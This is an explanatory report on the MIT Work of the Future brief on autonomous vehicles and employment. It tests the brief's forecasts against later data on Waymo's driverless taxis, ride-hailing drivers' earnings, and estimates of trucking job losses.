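# The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's Brief on Autonomous Vehicles and Employment

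## The brief, its authors and its main claims

In July 2020 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, a research brief on self-driving cars, trucks and buses and their effects on people who drive for a living. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) predicted that vehicles with no human driver on board would take at least a decade to spread widely in the United States, and would spread unevenly. They concluded that in the near term driving jobs would change more than vanish, which gave governments time to prepare if they started at once.

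The brief came out of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, commissioned the Task Force in the spring of 2018, when there was widespread alarm about robots taking jobs, and asked it to encourage realistic expectations of technology. The economist David Autor, the engineer and historian David Mindell, and the executive director, Elisabeth Reynolds, led more than 20 faculty members from 12 departments. Their final report, *The Work of the Future*, followed on November 17, 2020. In it, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) concluded that AI and robotics were taking years to affect the labor market. They were more worried that productivity had grown faster than most US workers' pay for four decades.

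### The authors

John Leonard is a professor of mechanical and ocean engineering who studies how mobile robots map their surroundings and work out where they are. He led MIT's team in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for self-driving vehicles run by the US military's research agency. The team was one of eleven to reach the final, according to the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's profile page, *John Leonard*. Leonard was cautious about the technology well before 2020. At a seminar described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *John Leonard* (2013), he said that driverless vehicles would need human intervention for the foreseeable future, until mapping and navigation got much better.

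Mindell had gone further in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, arguing that finding the best mix of human and machine control was a more meaningful problem than leaping immediately to full autonomy. The brief's endnotes twice quote his claim that "the machine that operates entirely independently of human direction is a useless machine." The third author, Erik Stayton, was a doctoral candidate who had written a master's thesis on the stories people tell about automated cars.

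Two of the three authors had commercial ties to the field, which are disclosed in the author notes at the end of the brief. Mindell founded Humatics, a company that develops technology for robots working in human environments. Leonard advises Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm. The institute's *Dr. John Leonard* gives his title as technical advisor, while its undated news item *Dr. John Leonard Participates in Harvard/NBC News Digital Forum* gives it as vice president of automated driving research. Leonard and colleagues wrote that large safety gains were within reach even with humans still at the wheel, citing the vision for Toyota's Guardian system set out by Gill Pratt, who is also at the institute. They also thanked Pratt for comments on a draft. None of this makes their forecast wrong, but Leonard and Mindell had both concluded years before they surveyed the evidence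 for the brief that humans would stay involved.

### The expectations they were answering

The brief disputes the optimistic predictions of the previous decade. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, wrote that Google's early prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive." In September 2012, at the signing of a California bill on driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people would experience them. In June 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla owners would soon be able to fall asleep in their cars and wake up at their destinations.

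The five years in Brin's prediction ended in 2017. Volvo, Audi, Toyota, Tesla and several other companies had set 2020 as a target for highly automated features, and some had already pushed their dates back when the brief appeared that year. At that point, the only taxis running without a safety driver (a person in the vehicle who watches the system and takes over if it fails) were part of the Arizona fleet of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project.

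### Levels of automation

Much of the confusion about self-driving cars comes from using one name for vehicles with different degrees of automation. The industry classifies them using the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering, or with braking and accelerating (adaptive cruise control, for example) | Drives, fully engaged at all times |
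| 2 | Handles some steering, braking and accelerating | Watches the road constantly, ready to intervene at once |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain settings | Can stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself within a limited area or set of conditions | Nothing, while the vehicle stays inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a human driver could | Nothing; the vehicle can be empty |

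Leonard and colleagues used the scale but criticized it. A level describes how much of the driving the machine does, but not its operational domain, which is the places, roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. A shuttle in an office park and a taxi serving every street downtown can both be Level 4, despite having little else in common. Leonard and colleagues left Level 5 out of their analysis because most of the forecasts they had read put it beyond 2040 or ruled it out altogether.

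The distinction that matters for employment is between Level 3 and Level 4 automation. A bus with Level 2 automation still needs one driver, just like a bus with no automation. Level 3 lets the driver look away for a while but still requires someone in the seat, so Leonard and colleagues treated it as equivalent to Level 2 when counting jobs.

They also doubted that Level 3 would have much success, because people stop paying attention when they have nothing to do. In 2013, a driver alone in a Waymo prototype fell asleep for 27 minutes at 60 miles per hour on a California highway, and the company then abandoned Level 2 and went straight to Level 4. A Level 3 system has to hand control back to a driver who may be similarly inattentive, and at highway speed its sensors cannot see far enough ahead to give enough warning. The authors therefore expected carmakers to limit Level 3 to slow traffic.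 Leonard repeated both points in *3 Questions*, the MIT Department of Mechanical Engineering's interview about the brief.

This argument covers the number of jobs but not their quality. Driver assistance could make professional driving easier, duller or worse paid without reducing the number of drivers. The authors accepted that it would change the nature of the work.

### Four scenarios, and the one that keeps the driver

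The brief considers four "possible mobility futures": personal cars with driver assistance, fleets of automated taxis, automated shuttles and buses, and platoons (linked convoys) of long-haul trucks. The authors expected all four to develop side by side and did not assign probabilities to them.

Driver assistance was the furthest along. By April 2020, Tesla owners had driven more than 3 billion miles with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. The parts supplier ZF was promising a Level 2 package for under $1,000, and General Motors planned to offer its own version on 22 models by 2023. Leonard and colleagues expected this growth to create software and engineering jobs at carmakers, plus some call-center jobs helping drivers remotely, for people with less technical training.

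They were more concerned about traffic. Other researchers already projected that vehicle-miles traveled, the total distance that all vehicles cover, would rise by 10 percent per decade as population and incomes grew. Cars that are less tiring to drive could push it higher, and could draw people who can afford them away from public transit, but no one knows how much higher. The brief cites a National Renewable Energy Laboratory study in which the effect of automation on energy use ranged from a 60 percent cut to a 200 percent increase, depending on how people respond to easier travel.

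### The jobs at stake

To show how many people automation might affect, Leonard and colleagues added up US Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts for six occupations and got 5,406,900 jobs in 2018. About 4.46 million of those are driving jobs. The rest are repair jobs, held by 770,100 service technicians and mechanics and 177,100 body and glass repairers. Using the full total as the number of drivers at risk overstates that number by about a fifth.

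The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published counts for 2024. The figures below come from its profiles *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, *Bus Drivers* and *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2018 | Jobs in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,958,800 | 2,235,100 | +14% |
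| Delivery truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 1,449,100 | 1,531,300 | +6% |
| Bus drivers | 681,400 | 546,100 | −20% |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs (the 2024 category also names shuttle drivers) | 370,400 | 447,900 | +21% |
| All four | 4,459,700 | 4,760,400 | +7% |

The country had about 300,000 more driving jobs in 2024 than in 2018, and truck drivers account for most of the increase. Mechanics' jobs also rose, to 805,600, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*. Because the Bureau now groups shuttle drivers with taxi drivers, part of the apparent shift from bus to taxi jobs may be relabeling. The combined count for buses and taxis fell by about 58,000. Blaming automation for that decline would be a mistake, because bus driving, the only category that shrank, is one where the authors saw little threat from automation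 for at least a decade.

These totals fit the brief's expectation of no sudden collapse, but they are a weak test of it. They end in 2024, so they leave out any effect driverless taxis have had since. They also count jobs, and 92 percent of taxi drivers (including ride-hailing drivers, whom the Bureau puts in the same group) are self-employed. A self-employed driver who loses half of her passengers to driverless taxis is still counted as employed, so the damage would appear first in her earnings.

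The Bureau also projects growth from 2024 to 2034, of 4 percent for heavy truck drivers, 8 percent for delivery drivers and 9 percent for the taxi group. It attributes this growth to demand for freight, deliveries and rides, without mentioning driverless vehicles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, 2026, is a newer round that runs to 2035.

### The key findings

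Leonard and colleagues put five findings at the front of the brief:

- Fully automated driving with no safety driver on board will take at least a decade to deploy widely, and longer in rural areas and places with hard winters.
- It will expand gradually, region by region and in specific kinds of transportation, so availability will vary greatly across the country.
- The transition "will not be jobless." New work will appear, such as managing vehicles remotely, but its quality is uncertain and depends partly on policy.
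- Automated vehicles are one element in a mix of transport and could feed passengers to public transit instead of replacing it, though they could also worsen congestion.
- Better infrastructure, from roads to communications networks and technical standards, would help automated vehicles and bring wider benefits for jobs, access and the environment.

The brief does not define "widespread," whether as a number of cities, a number of vehicles or a share of trips, so its headline forecast is hard to test. "Not jobless" means only that automated transport will employ some people. Whether it will employ as many as it displaces is, in substance, one of the questions the brief lists as "not yet fully answered," and the brief warns that rapid replacement of drivers would be an employment crisis.

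### How they reached them

The brief synthesizes forecasts published between 2013 and 2019 by firms such as Morgan Stanley, KPMG and McKinsey and by the research organization RAND, along with academic studies and simulations, government reports about electric vehicles, and news coverage. It also draws on its authors' years of work with automated systems in the deep ocean, in aerospace and in the car industry. They did not build an employment model, and they took the job-loss estimates they needed, such as the one for trucking, from other sources.

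Their conclusion about jobs is therefore reassuring mainly if driverless vehicles spread slowly, giving workers time to retrain and policymakers time to act. They expected slow adoption chiefly because of technical difficulty, cost and the trouble of moving a system from one place to another, but the published forecasts gave them little firm support. They noted that two studies of adoption had high and low scenarios a decade or more apart, and took this to show how much such estimates depend on assumptions about cost, technology and type of service.

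In places they also claimed more agreement than there was. They wrote that "even the most optimistic timelines" put widespread Level 4 driving more than a decade away, citing a 2017 McKinsey article. Yet the same brief reports a more optimistic timeline, the trucking company TuSimple's plan for a nationwide Level 4 freight network in 2024. The authors were right to be skeptical of that plan.

### Reception and reuse

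The trade press mostly repeated the forecast. ITS Digest led with the finding that deployment over large areas would take at least a decade. FreightWaves' *Wide use of self-driving vehicles 'at least' a decade away* contrasted the brief's caution with the plans of TuSimple and of Aurora, another developer of self-driving trucks, and noted that the brief's conclusions drew on existing research. Its subheading, however, said without a time limit that autonomous vehicles "won't lead to widespread job losses," whereas Leonard and colleagues had been reassuring only about the next decade and had not committed to a view on later ones.

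The Task Force repeated the argument in a book from MIT Press. *Hitting the Books* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2022), an excerpt published by the technology site Engadget, keeps the brief's phrase about jobs and its forecast of a slow shift, with "limited use by 2030" even in trucking. It adds newer evidence for caution, including Uber's sale of its driverless car unit in late 2020 after spending billions of dollars with few results. It also cites a 2018 report by the economist Susan Helper and colleagues to explain why speed matters so much. Automating every vehicle at once would put millions of people out of work, whereas retirements and generational change could absorb a transition lasting thirty years. Mindell co-wrote both the brief and the book, so the book does not independently confirm the forecast.

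## Driverless taxis and the forecast of slow, uneven deployment

The brief's reassurance about jobs depends on its forecast of slow adoption. Taxis are a good way to test the reasons for that forecast, because Waymo already had a small driverless service in 2020 and California's regulator now publishes detailed figures on what the company's cars do.

### Why the authors expected slow progress

Most Level 4 cars in 2020 needed a detailed map to drive. The car compared its sensor readings with the readings expected from the map, and used the difference to work out its position to within a few centimeters. Leonard and colleagues pointed out that these maps were slow and expensive to make, and that companies had to keep updating them as streets changed. If the map was wrong, the system or a human operator had to notice quickly.

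This is one reason companies use geofencing, which means limiting automated driving to a mapped, predefined area. Companies can start early by leaving out streets their cars cannot handle. Geofencing also limits most of the effect on jobs to that area.

Weather also limits where driverless taxis can operate. Cameras have trouble with direct sunlight and darkness, and bad weather interferes with other sensors, so companies did much of their testing in sunny states such as California and Arizona. That created another problem, because a machine-learning system can fail in surroundings that look very different from its training data.

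Streets also vary within a city. A side street with a 25 mph limit is easier than a 45 mph arterial road, and a turn across oncoming traffic is harder without a signal. The brief therefore forecast that success in one neighborhood would carry over slowly to the next. It praised Waymo's driverless service in Chandler, Arizona, but said the service might take a long time to reach places without Arizona's dry, sunny climate.

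Cost was another obstacle. Level 4 cars needed complex sensors and computers that nobody was yet making in large numbers, and some published models of adoption had underestimated current costs by almost a factor of ten. Companies also had to pay people to supervise the cars remotely, and it was unclear how many cars one person could watch. The brief cites a case study of San Francisco by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, who found that even without expensive hardware, driverless taxis would struggle to compete on cost with owning a car because of remote oversight, licensing, insurance and maintenance. Filling more seats would help, but passengers strongly dislike sharing taxis.

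Nunes and Hernandez compared driverless taxis with private cars, whereas someone hailing a ride is usually choosing between Waymo and Uber. Waymo's later popularity in San Francisco therefore does not refute them, and their question about the mass market is still open. Gridwise Analytics (2026), a firm that tracks ride-hailing drivers' trips and pay, cites S&P Global projections that driverless services will probably need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale. Rides with a human driver cost about $3.25 a mile. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), platforms such as Uber and Lyft are still more profitable than driverless taxi operators.

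Finally, the authors compared driverless vehicles with pilotless aircraft, which took more than seven decades to find even niche uses, partly because piloted aircraft benefited from the same advances. Driver assistance could similarly help human drivers remain competitive. The comparison is weaker for taxis, though, because driver assistance can make a taxi driver safer, but the passenger still has to pay for the driver's time. An airline spreads the cost of its pilots over many passengers, whereas a taxi driver usually has one customer at a time, so removing the driver saves far more per passenger.

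### What they predicted

Leonard and colleagues expected fully automated driving to stay within "limited geographic regions and climates for at least the next decade," or until at least mid-2030. It would reach rural areas and places with hard winters later. They expected Level 4 taxi services to be gradually increasing by 2025 and to spread across urban areas.

The brief does not define "widespread", so its main forecast is almost impossible to refute. If 14 cities do not count as widespread, 40 might not either. The predictions about climate, rural areas and 2025 are easier to check, although people can still disagree about what counts as gradual. The decade has more than three years left, so a forecast that looks right in December 2026 could still turn out wrong.

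### Waymo's growth and setbacks

The brief reports that in early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, 5 to 10 percent of them without a backup driver. (The figures come from a news article published in December 2019.) That works out to roughly 50 to 200 driverless rides a week. On some of them, a van carrying two Waymo employees reportedly followed the car in case it got stuck.

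By June 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities with 3,500 vehicles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The number of driverless rides had grown at least 2,500-fold, doubling every six or seven months on average. Mapping has been less of an obstacle than the brief suggested. Waymo can sometimes start selling rides in a city within months of mapping it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis.

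In September 2026 Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The figures below are from The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown.

| City | Vehicles | Service area (square miles) |
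|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 60 |
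| Denver | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 |

The areas total about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo began adding nearly 250 more in late October, in five of its existing markets.

The blog post's estimate of 4 million rides a month is probably much too high. It scales up from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. But Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in all of California, including Los Angeles, in September, its busiest month yet in the state, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of a regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

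Denver is the only city in the table with long, snowy winters, so it is the first real test of the brief's claims about climate. Waymo has been cautious there, leaving out Denver when it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app on October 14 (*From the road*, 2026). Denver's first winter with public riders has barely begun, so it is too early to know how well the service handles snow. S&P Global (2025) described Waymo as already serving Detroit in November 2025, which would have been an earlier test. But Detroit is not on the September 2026 list, and Quartz still included it among the cities Waymo was preparing to enter in 2026.

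Freeways have caused more trouble than snow so far. Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and began to return at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September, only about 8 percent above the April peak.

On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The brief had noted that limited-access highways are fairly predictable but that construction and debris can confuse an automated system. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, providing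 more than half a million rides a week, about the same as in June. In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had predicted more than 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal, but the company now seems unable to reach that number.

### The driverless share of ride-hailing

The driverless share of US ride-hailing trips is almost certainly still in the low single digits, though no published figure appears to exist. Uber completes more than 1 million rides an hour worldwide, according to Digital Today, so Waymo's weekly rides equal about half an hour of Uber's, or 0.3 percent of Uber's weekly total. The share within the United States must be higher, because Uber's total covers many countries. JPMorgan analysts expect Waymo to have 7 percent of the US market by 2030, Sherwood News reports, and S&P Global does not expect driverless rides to overtake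 human-driven ones until about 2041.

Driverless taxis have a much larger share of ride-hailing spending in the cities Waymo has served longest. The research firm YipitData estimated in 2026 that they took 15 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. A year earlier, YipitData had put Waymo's share of the San Francisco market at 27 percent, ahead of Lyft's, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). The two estimates probably cover different areas or measure different things, so they are not good evidence of a decline. Even in Los Angeles County, only 5 percent of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with about 28 percent who had used ride-hailing with a driver, according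 to a survey by USC Schaeffer, a research center at the University of Southern California.

The brief's forecast has held up well on geography. More than six years after the brief appeared, Waymo serves parts of 14 cities, only one of which has hard winters, and its cars have again stopped using freeways. The forecast looks too cautious about speed, since growth of several thousand times is hard to call gradual. A service that takes 15 percent of spending in a city is also big enough to matter to drivers there, whatever its national share.

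### Extending ride-hailing or replacing it

Leonard and colleagues thought driverless fleets would extend existing taxi and ride-hailing businesses without replacing them. Driverless cars would serve particular neighborhoods or mapped corridors, such as the route from downtown to the airport, and human drivers would take the trips outside those areas or in bad weather.

Something like this has happened in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers get Waymo's cars through Uber's app. Antipov (2026) reports in *Таксуете на своей машине в надежде заработать* that an Atlanta passenger who orders an ordinary Uber may get a Waymo at no extra cost, or can choose a human driver. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, Waymo sells rides through its own app and competes directly with Uber and Lyft.

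The brief also cites modeling by other MIT researchers in which a mature system of automated taxis captured only 6 to 16 percent of trips, depending on geography and public transit. It uses this to show that personal cars would survive, and the modeling supports that point, but it should not reassure taxi drivers. The percentages are shares of all trips, and taxis and ride-hailing together account for only a small part of those in most American cities. A driverless fleet with 6 percent of all trips could be larger than today's entire taxi and ride-hailing business.

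Some evidence suggests that driverless taxis have added rides so far. In August 2026, YipitData compared 268 established Uber riders who had started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same markets who had not. The Waymo users averaged 25.3 rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo in the first half of 2026, up 11 percent from 22.8 a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell, but at nearly the same rate as the other group's. However, the sample of Waymo users is small, and they already rode much more than the other group, which averaged 12.9 rides in the first half of 2025. People who were about to travel more may also have been more likely to try Waymo.

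### Drivers' earnings

No published study appears to isolate the effect of driverless taxis on drivers' pay, hours or numbers. The best available figures are mixed. They come from Gridwise, which has compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with national trends.

In the January 2026 report, Gridwise Analytics found that drivers in the five cities were completing 5.32 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a drop of 2.56 percent nationwide. The drop in Los Angeles was nearly 10 percent. Hourly pay before tips rose by about 2 percent nationwide but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. *The robots arrive, and human drivers take a 6.9% pay cut* (Ghauri, 2025) quotes earlier Gridwise figures that also showed lower earnings in those three cities and in Austin.

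A later report, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, found much better results for San Francisco drivers, who earned 16 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The median fare stayed at $16.95, but the share that Uber and Lyft kept fell from 19.0 to 10.2 percent. The companies may have taken less to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. The two San Francisco results can both be true, because drivers who work longer hours can earn more in a quarter while making less per hour. Average quarterly earnings would also rise if part-time drivers quit.

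Los Angeles drivers have not had the same relief. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also relies on Gridwise data, reports that the platforms' share fell by only 3.3 percent there, compared with 46.3 percent in San Francisco, and that drivers have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Protests in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025 also reduced even Waymo's ridership. Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effects of driverless taxis from those of other changes in these markets.

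A drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower incomes, but its only evidence is anecdotes and screenshots of members' earnings, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). A union representative acknowledged that gas, insurance and maintenance costs could be partly responsible. Uber's response may be more telling, since the company says it is already taking on fewer new drivers in Atlanta, as Antipov reports. Ride-hailing work could shrink this way for years without layoffs. The 3,300 job cuts that Uber announced in September 2026 were of employees, which its drivers are not (Gunn, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*, 2026).

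### Empty miles and congestion

Leonard and colleagues warned that driverless taxis could worsen congestion if cheaper travel led people to take more trips. Judging by the California data, cars driving around empty could also add to it.

Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in the state in the third quarter of 2026 were without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so Waymo's cars drove almost four empty miles per ride. Total mileage rose 18 percent to 33.3 million, while the number of rides fell 3 percent.

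Some of this may be temporary. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that cars were being used to prepare for new service areas, and that the freeway pause left them badly distributed. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier climbed from 45 to about 58 percent as the service matured, and it could recover.

The figures do not show that Waymo has made congestion worse overall, because human ride-hailing drivers also travel empty between passengers, and only the difference would count as extra traffic from automation. The 33.3 million miles are also a tiny part of California's driving in a quarter, although they are mostly in a few cities. Empty driving does cost Waymo money by adding to the oversight costs that Nunes and Hernandez worried about. Its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous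 quarter even though far more of the miles were empty.

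## Long-haul trucks and truck-driving jobs

Leonard and colleagues expected automation to affect trucking jobs before taxi and transit jobs. So far the reverse has happened. Waymo runs thousands of driverless taxis, while Aurora, which began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in April 2025, was still aiming for its first 200 trucks in 2026. Their forecast about timing looks more likely to hold, since they expected only limited use of Level 4 trucks by 2030.

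### Why trucks looked easier

Long-haul trucks spend most of their journeys on highways, which are simpler and more consistent than crowded city streets. *Driverless?* (2018), Viscelli's report based on interviews with engineers, trucking firms, drivers and unions, explained that the commercial case was also strong. Federal rules require drivers to take ten-hour breaks, so a truck that didn't have to stop for them could do about twice the work. Developers expected the self-driving equipment to add less than 20 percent to the price of a new tractor (the front unit, with the engine and cab) if sensors became much cheaper.

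Highways are simpler most of the time, but Leonard and colleagues pointed out that rare events, such as a police officer standing in the road, are arguably harder to handle at highway speed. At 65 mph, a truck covers 95 feet every second and has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Its sensors have to detect hazards from much farther away, and its software has less time to decide what to do.

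The brief makes both arguments without saying which matters more. The slow progress of autonomous trucks since then suggests it underrated the second, although Waymo's head start and larger budget probably explain some of the gap between taxis and trucks.

The brief also notes that truck drivers load, unload and maintain their vehicles, and concludes that having a person on board would still be valuable. This doesn't follow, because people who don't travel with the truck could do that work.

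### Viscelli's six scenarios

Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, described six ways trucking companies might use the technology. The six differ mainly in which parts of the work people would still do.

| Scenario | What the truck does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human platooning | Following trucks match the lead truck's speed and braking | Every truck has a driver; those behind still steer |
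| Human–drone platooning | Trucks with nobody on board follow a lead truck on the highway | One driver leads the convoy and handles breakdowns; others do the local driving |
| Highway automation with remote driving | Drives itself on the highway | Remote operators drive it on local streets; dock workers couple trailers, fuel and inspect |
| Autopilot | Drives itself on the highway while the driver sleeps in the back | The same driver handles local streets, loading, fueling and customers |
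| Exit-to-exit | Drives itself between transfer yards beside the highway | Local drivers bring and collect trailers; yard workers fuel and inspect |
| Facility-to-facility | Drives itself from warehouse to warehouse | Nobody drives; warehouse workers do the other tasks |

Viscelli thought exit-to-exit automation was the most likely scenario. A local driver would take a full trailer to a yard near an interstate exit, unhitch it, and leave with one that had just arrived. An automated tractor would haul the first trailer to a yard near its destination, where another local driver would pick it up. Two shorter and probably worse-paid local jobs would replace the long-distance driver's job.

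He preferred human–drone platooning, in which automated trucks follow an experienced driver. The engineering is easier because the automated trucks could mostly copy the lead driver's decisions, and the lead driver's job would become more skilled. Leonard and colleagues also thought these convoys might be viable sooner than trucks with no operator at all, and wrote that early platooning systems would have limited impact on jobs. That is true only if every truck keeps its driver, since a convoy of three with a single driver needs two fewer people on the highway.

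Leonard and colleagues saw strong economic appeal in letting the driver sleep while the truck drives itself, but doubted this would be safe without remote backup for many years. They noted that even cargo planes, which fly in a simpler environment, had not reached that point. Viscelli objected to the working conditions. A typical 500-mile load might involve about nine hours of automated highway driving, with hours of loading, waiting and local driving at either end. Drivers paid by the mile or the load would be tempted to keep the truck moving and sleep in fragments. Experienced truckers who train beginners already live much like this, often working more than 100 hours a week in violation of federal rules.

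### Where the 294,000 figure comes from

Leonard and colleagues reported that Viscelli projected about 294,000 truck-driving jobs would be at risk in 25 years. In Viscelli's own report, however, the figure is an estimate of how many drivers large carriers had around 2017 in the kinds of trucking that are easiest to automate. The 25 years come from a separate timetable, which he described as the most aggressive he could realistically envision.

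He estimated most of the jobs by dividing the big carriers' revenue by their revenue per driver. For standard, unrefrigerated trailers carrying one customer's freight, $30.5 billion divided by $174,000 gives about 175,000 drivers. The same method gives 36,000 for refrigerated trailers. Less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' shipments in one trailer, had about 127,000 drivers. He assumed that 40 percent of them drove long-distance routes, which gives 51,000. He also counted about 32,000 tractors that UPS and FedEx might be using to move parcels between depots.

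The 40 percent is a rough average from his conversations. He heard that some companies used as few as 20 percent of their drivers on these routes and others as many as 45 percent. Applying those extremes to the whole segment would change the total to about 268,000 or 300,000, so this assumption has little effect on the total.

The total is 15 percent of the 1,958,800 heavy-truck jobs that the brief lists for 2018. Spread evenly over 25 years, it would average about 11,800 jobs a year, or 0.6 percent of the occupation. Viscelli, however, expected only several thousand automated trucks after ten years, with these largely replacing drivers on standard long-haul routes between years 15 and 25. If all the losses fell in those last ten years, they would average 29,400 a year.

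Losses on that scale might cause few layoffs at the companies that haul full trailers for a single customer. Some of the largest replace more than their whole workforce every year, because the pay is low for the hours and drivers spend weeks away from home. These companies could shrink by hiring fewer people. The 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel drivers have more to lose. They are older and rarely quit, many belong to a union, and they earned about $60,000 to $69,000 a year on average.

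Viscelli's total does not include drivers at smaller carriers, who could lose work if their employers cannot afford the new trucks. He thought that perhaps none of the 38 carriers on his list with less than $100 million in revenue from standard trailers would manage the change. The total also excludes companies' in-house fleets, some of which he expected to switch to automated carriers eventually. Because it counts only jobs, it leaves out pay cuts for drivers who keep working on routes where automated trucks have pushed down prices.

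The estimate also includes only job losses. Viscelli expected cheaper freight and online shopping to create many new driving jobs in local haulage and home delivery, perhaps more than automation would remove.

Leonard and colleagues expected automation to harm local delivery jobs less than long-haul ones. A delivery vehicle must be able to reach every household, and then somebody has to carry the package to the door. Vehicles that carry only packages can be simpler than taxis, but robots still had great difficulty with stairs, uneven ground and handling objects.

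Local pickup and delivery drivers earned an average of $35,610, about half as much as long-distance less-than-truckload drivers, so the prospect of local work may not reassure a long-haul driver who loses a job. Viscelli worried more about this pay gap than about the number of jobs.

### Other estimates

Other researchers have produced much larger and much smaller numbers, largely because they were counting different things.

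In *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020), the economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco argued that forecasts of millions of lost trucking jobs were exaggerated. Some forecasters had misread the occupational statistics and counted too many truckers. Drivers also do much besides driving, and long-haul work, the easiest kind to automate, accounts for a minority of the jobs. Their reasoning is consistent with Viscelli's approach, although the point about other tasks applies better to the occupation as a whole than to drivers who mostly haul trailers between depots.

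Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and colleagues simulated how automation would affect driving jobs of all kinds. They estimated in 2018 that it would eliminate the jobs of 1.3 to 2.3 million workers over 30 years. This would add only about 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points to the national unemployment rate at the peak, because most of those workers would find other jobs or leave the labor force.

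Leonard and colleagues dismissed these simulations, saying that they assumed all driving would be fully automated by 2050, which they called extremely unlikely. That may overstate the assumption, because Groshen and colleagues put the peak in unemployment between 2045 and 2060, which suggests that their slower simulations continued past 2050. Groshen's estimate is still several times Viscelli's, mainly because it included taxis, buses and delivery vans and assumed that the technology would eventually work almost everywhere.

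Weather makes an even bigger difference. Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) used freight shipment data to study exit-to-exit trucking. If the trucks could operate only in southern states, automation would affect about 10 percent of long-haul operating hours. If they could operate nationwide in all weather, including northern winters, it would affect up to 94 percent. These are shares of long-haul hours, so they can't be compared directly with Viscelli's 15 percent of all heavy-truck jobs.

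### Starsky, TuSimple and the end of platooning

Several companies had already promised much faster progress when the brief appeared. In 2018, Starsky Robotics became the first company to send a truck down a public highway with nobody on board, for 7 miles in Florida. It planned for remote operators to take over when needed, which would have let truckers go home every night. Starsky closed in early 2020, and its co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, partly blamed the difficulty of teaching machine-learning systems to handle unusual situations. Viscelli had rated remote driving the least likely of his scenarios because it needs reliable communications and costly control centers in addition to everything highway automation requires.

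TuSimple planned to run Level 4 trucks from Los Angeles to Jacksonville by 2023 and across the country in 2024. It completed a run in Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, but two years later it was winding down its US business. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects."

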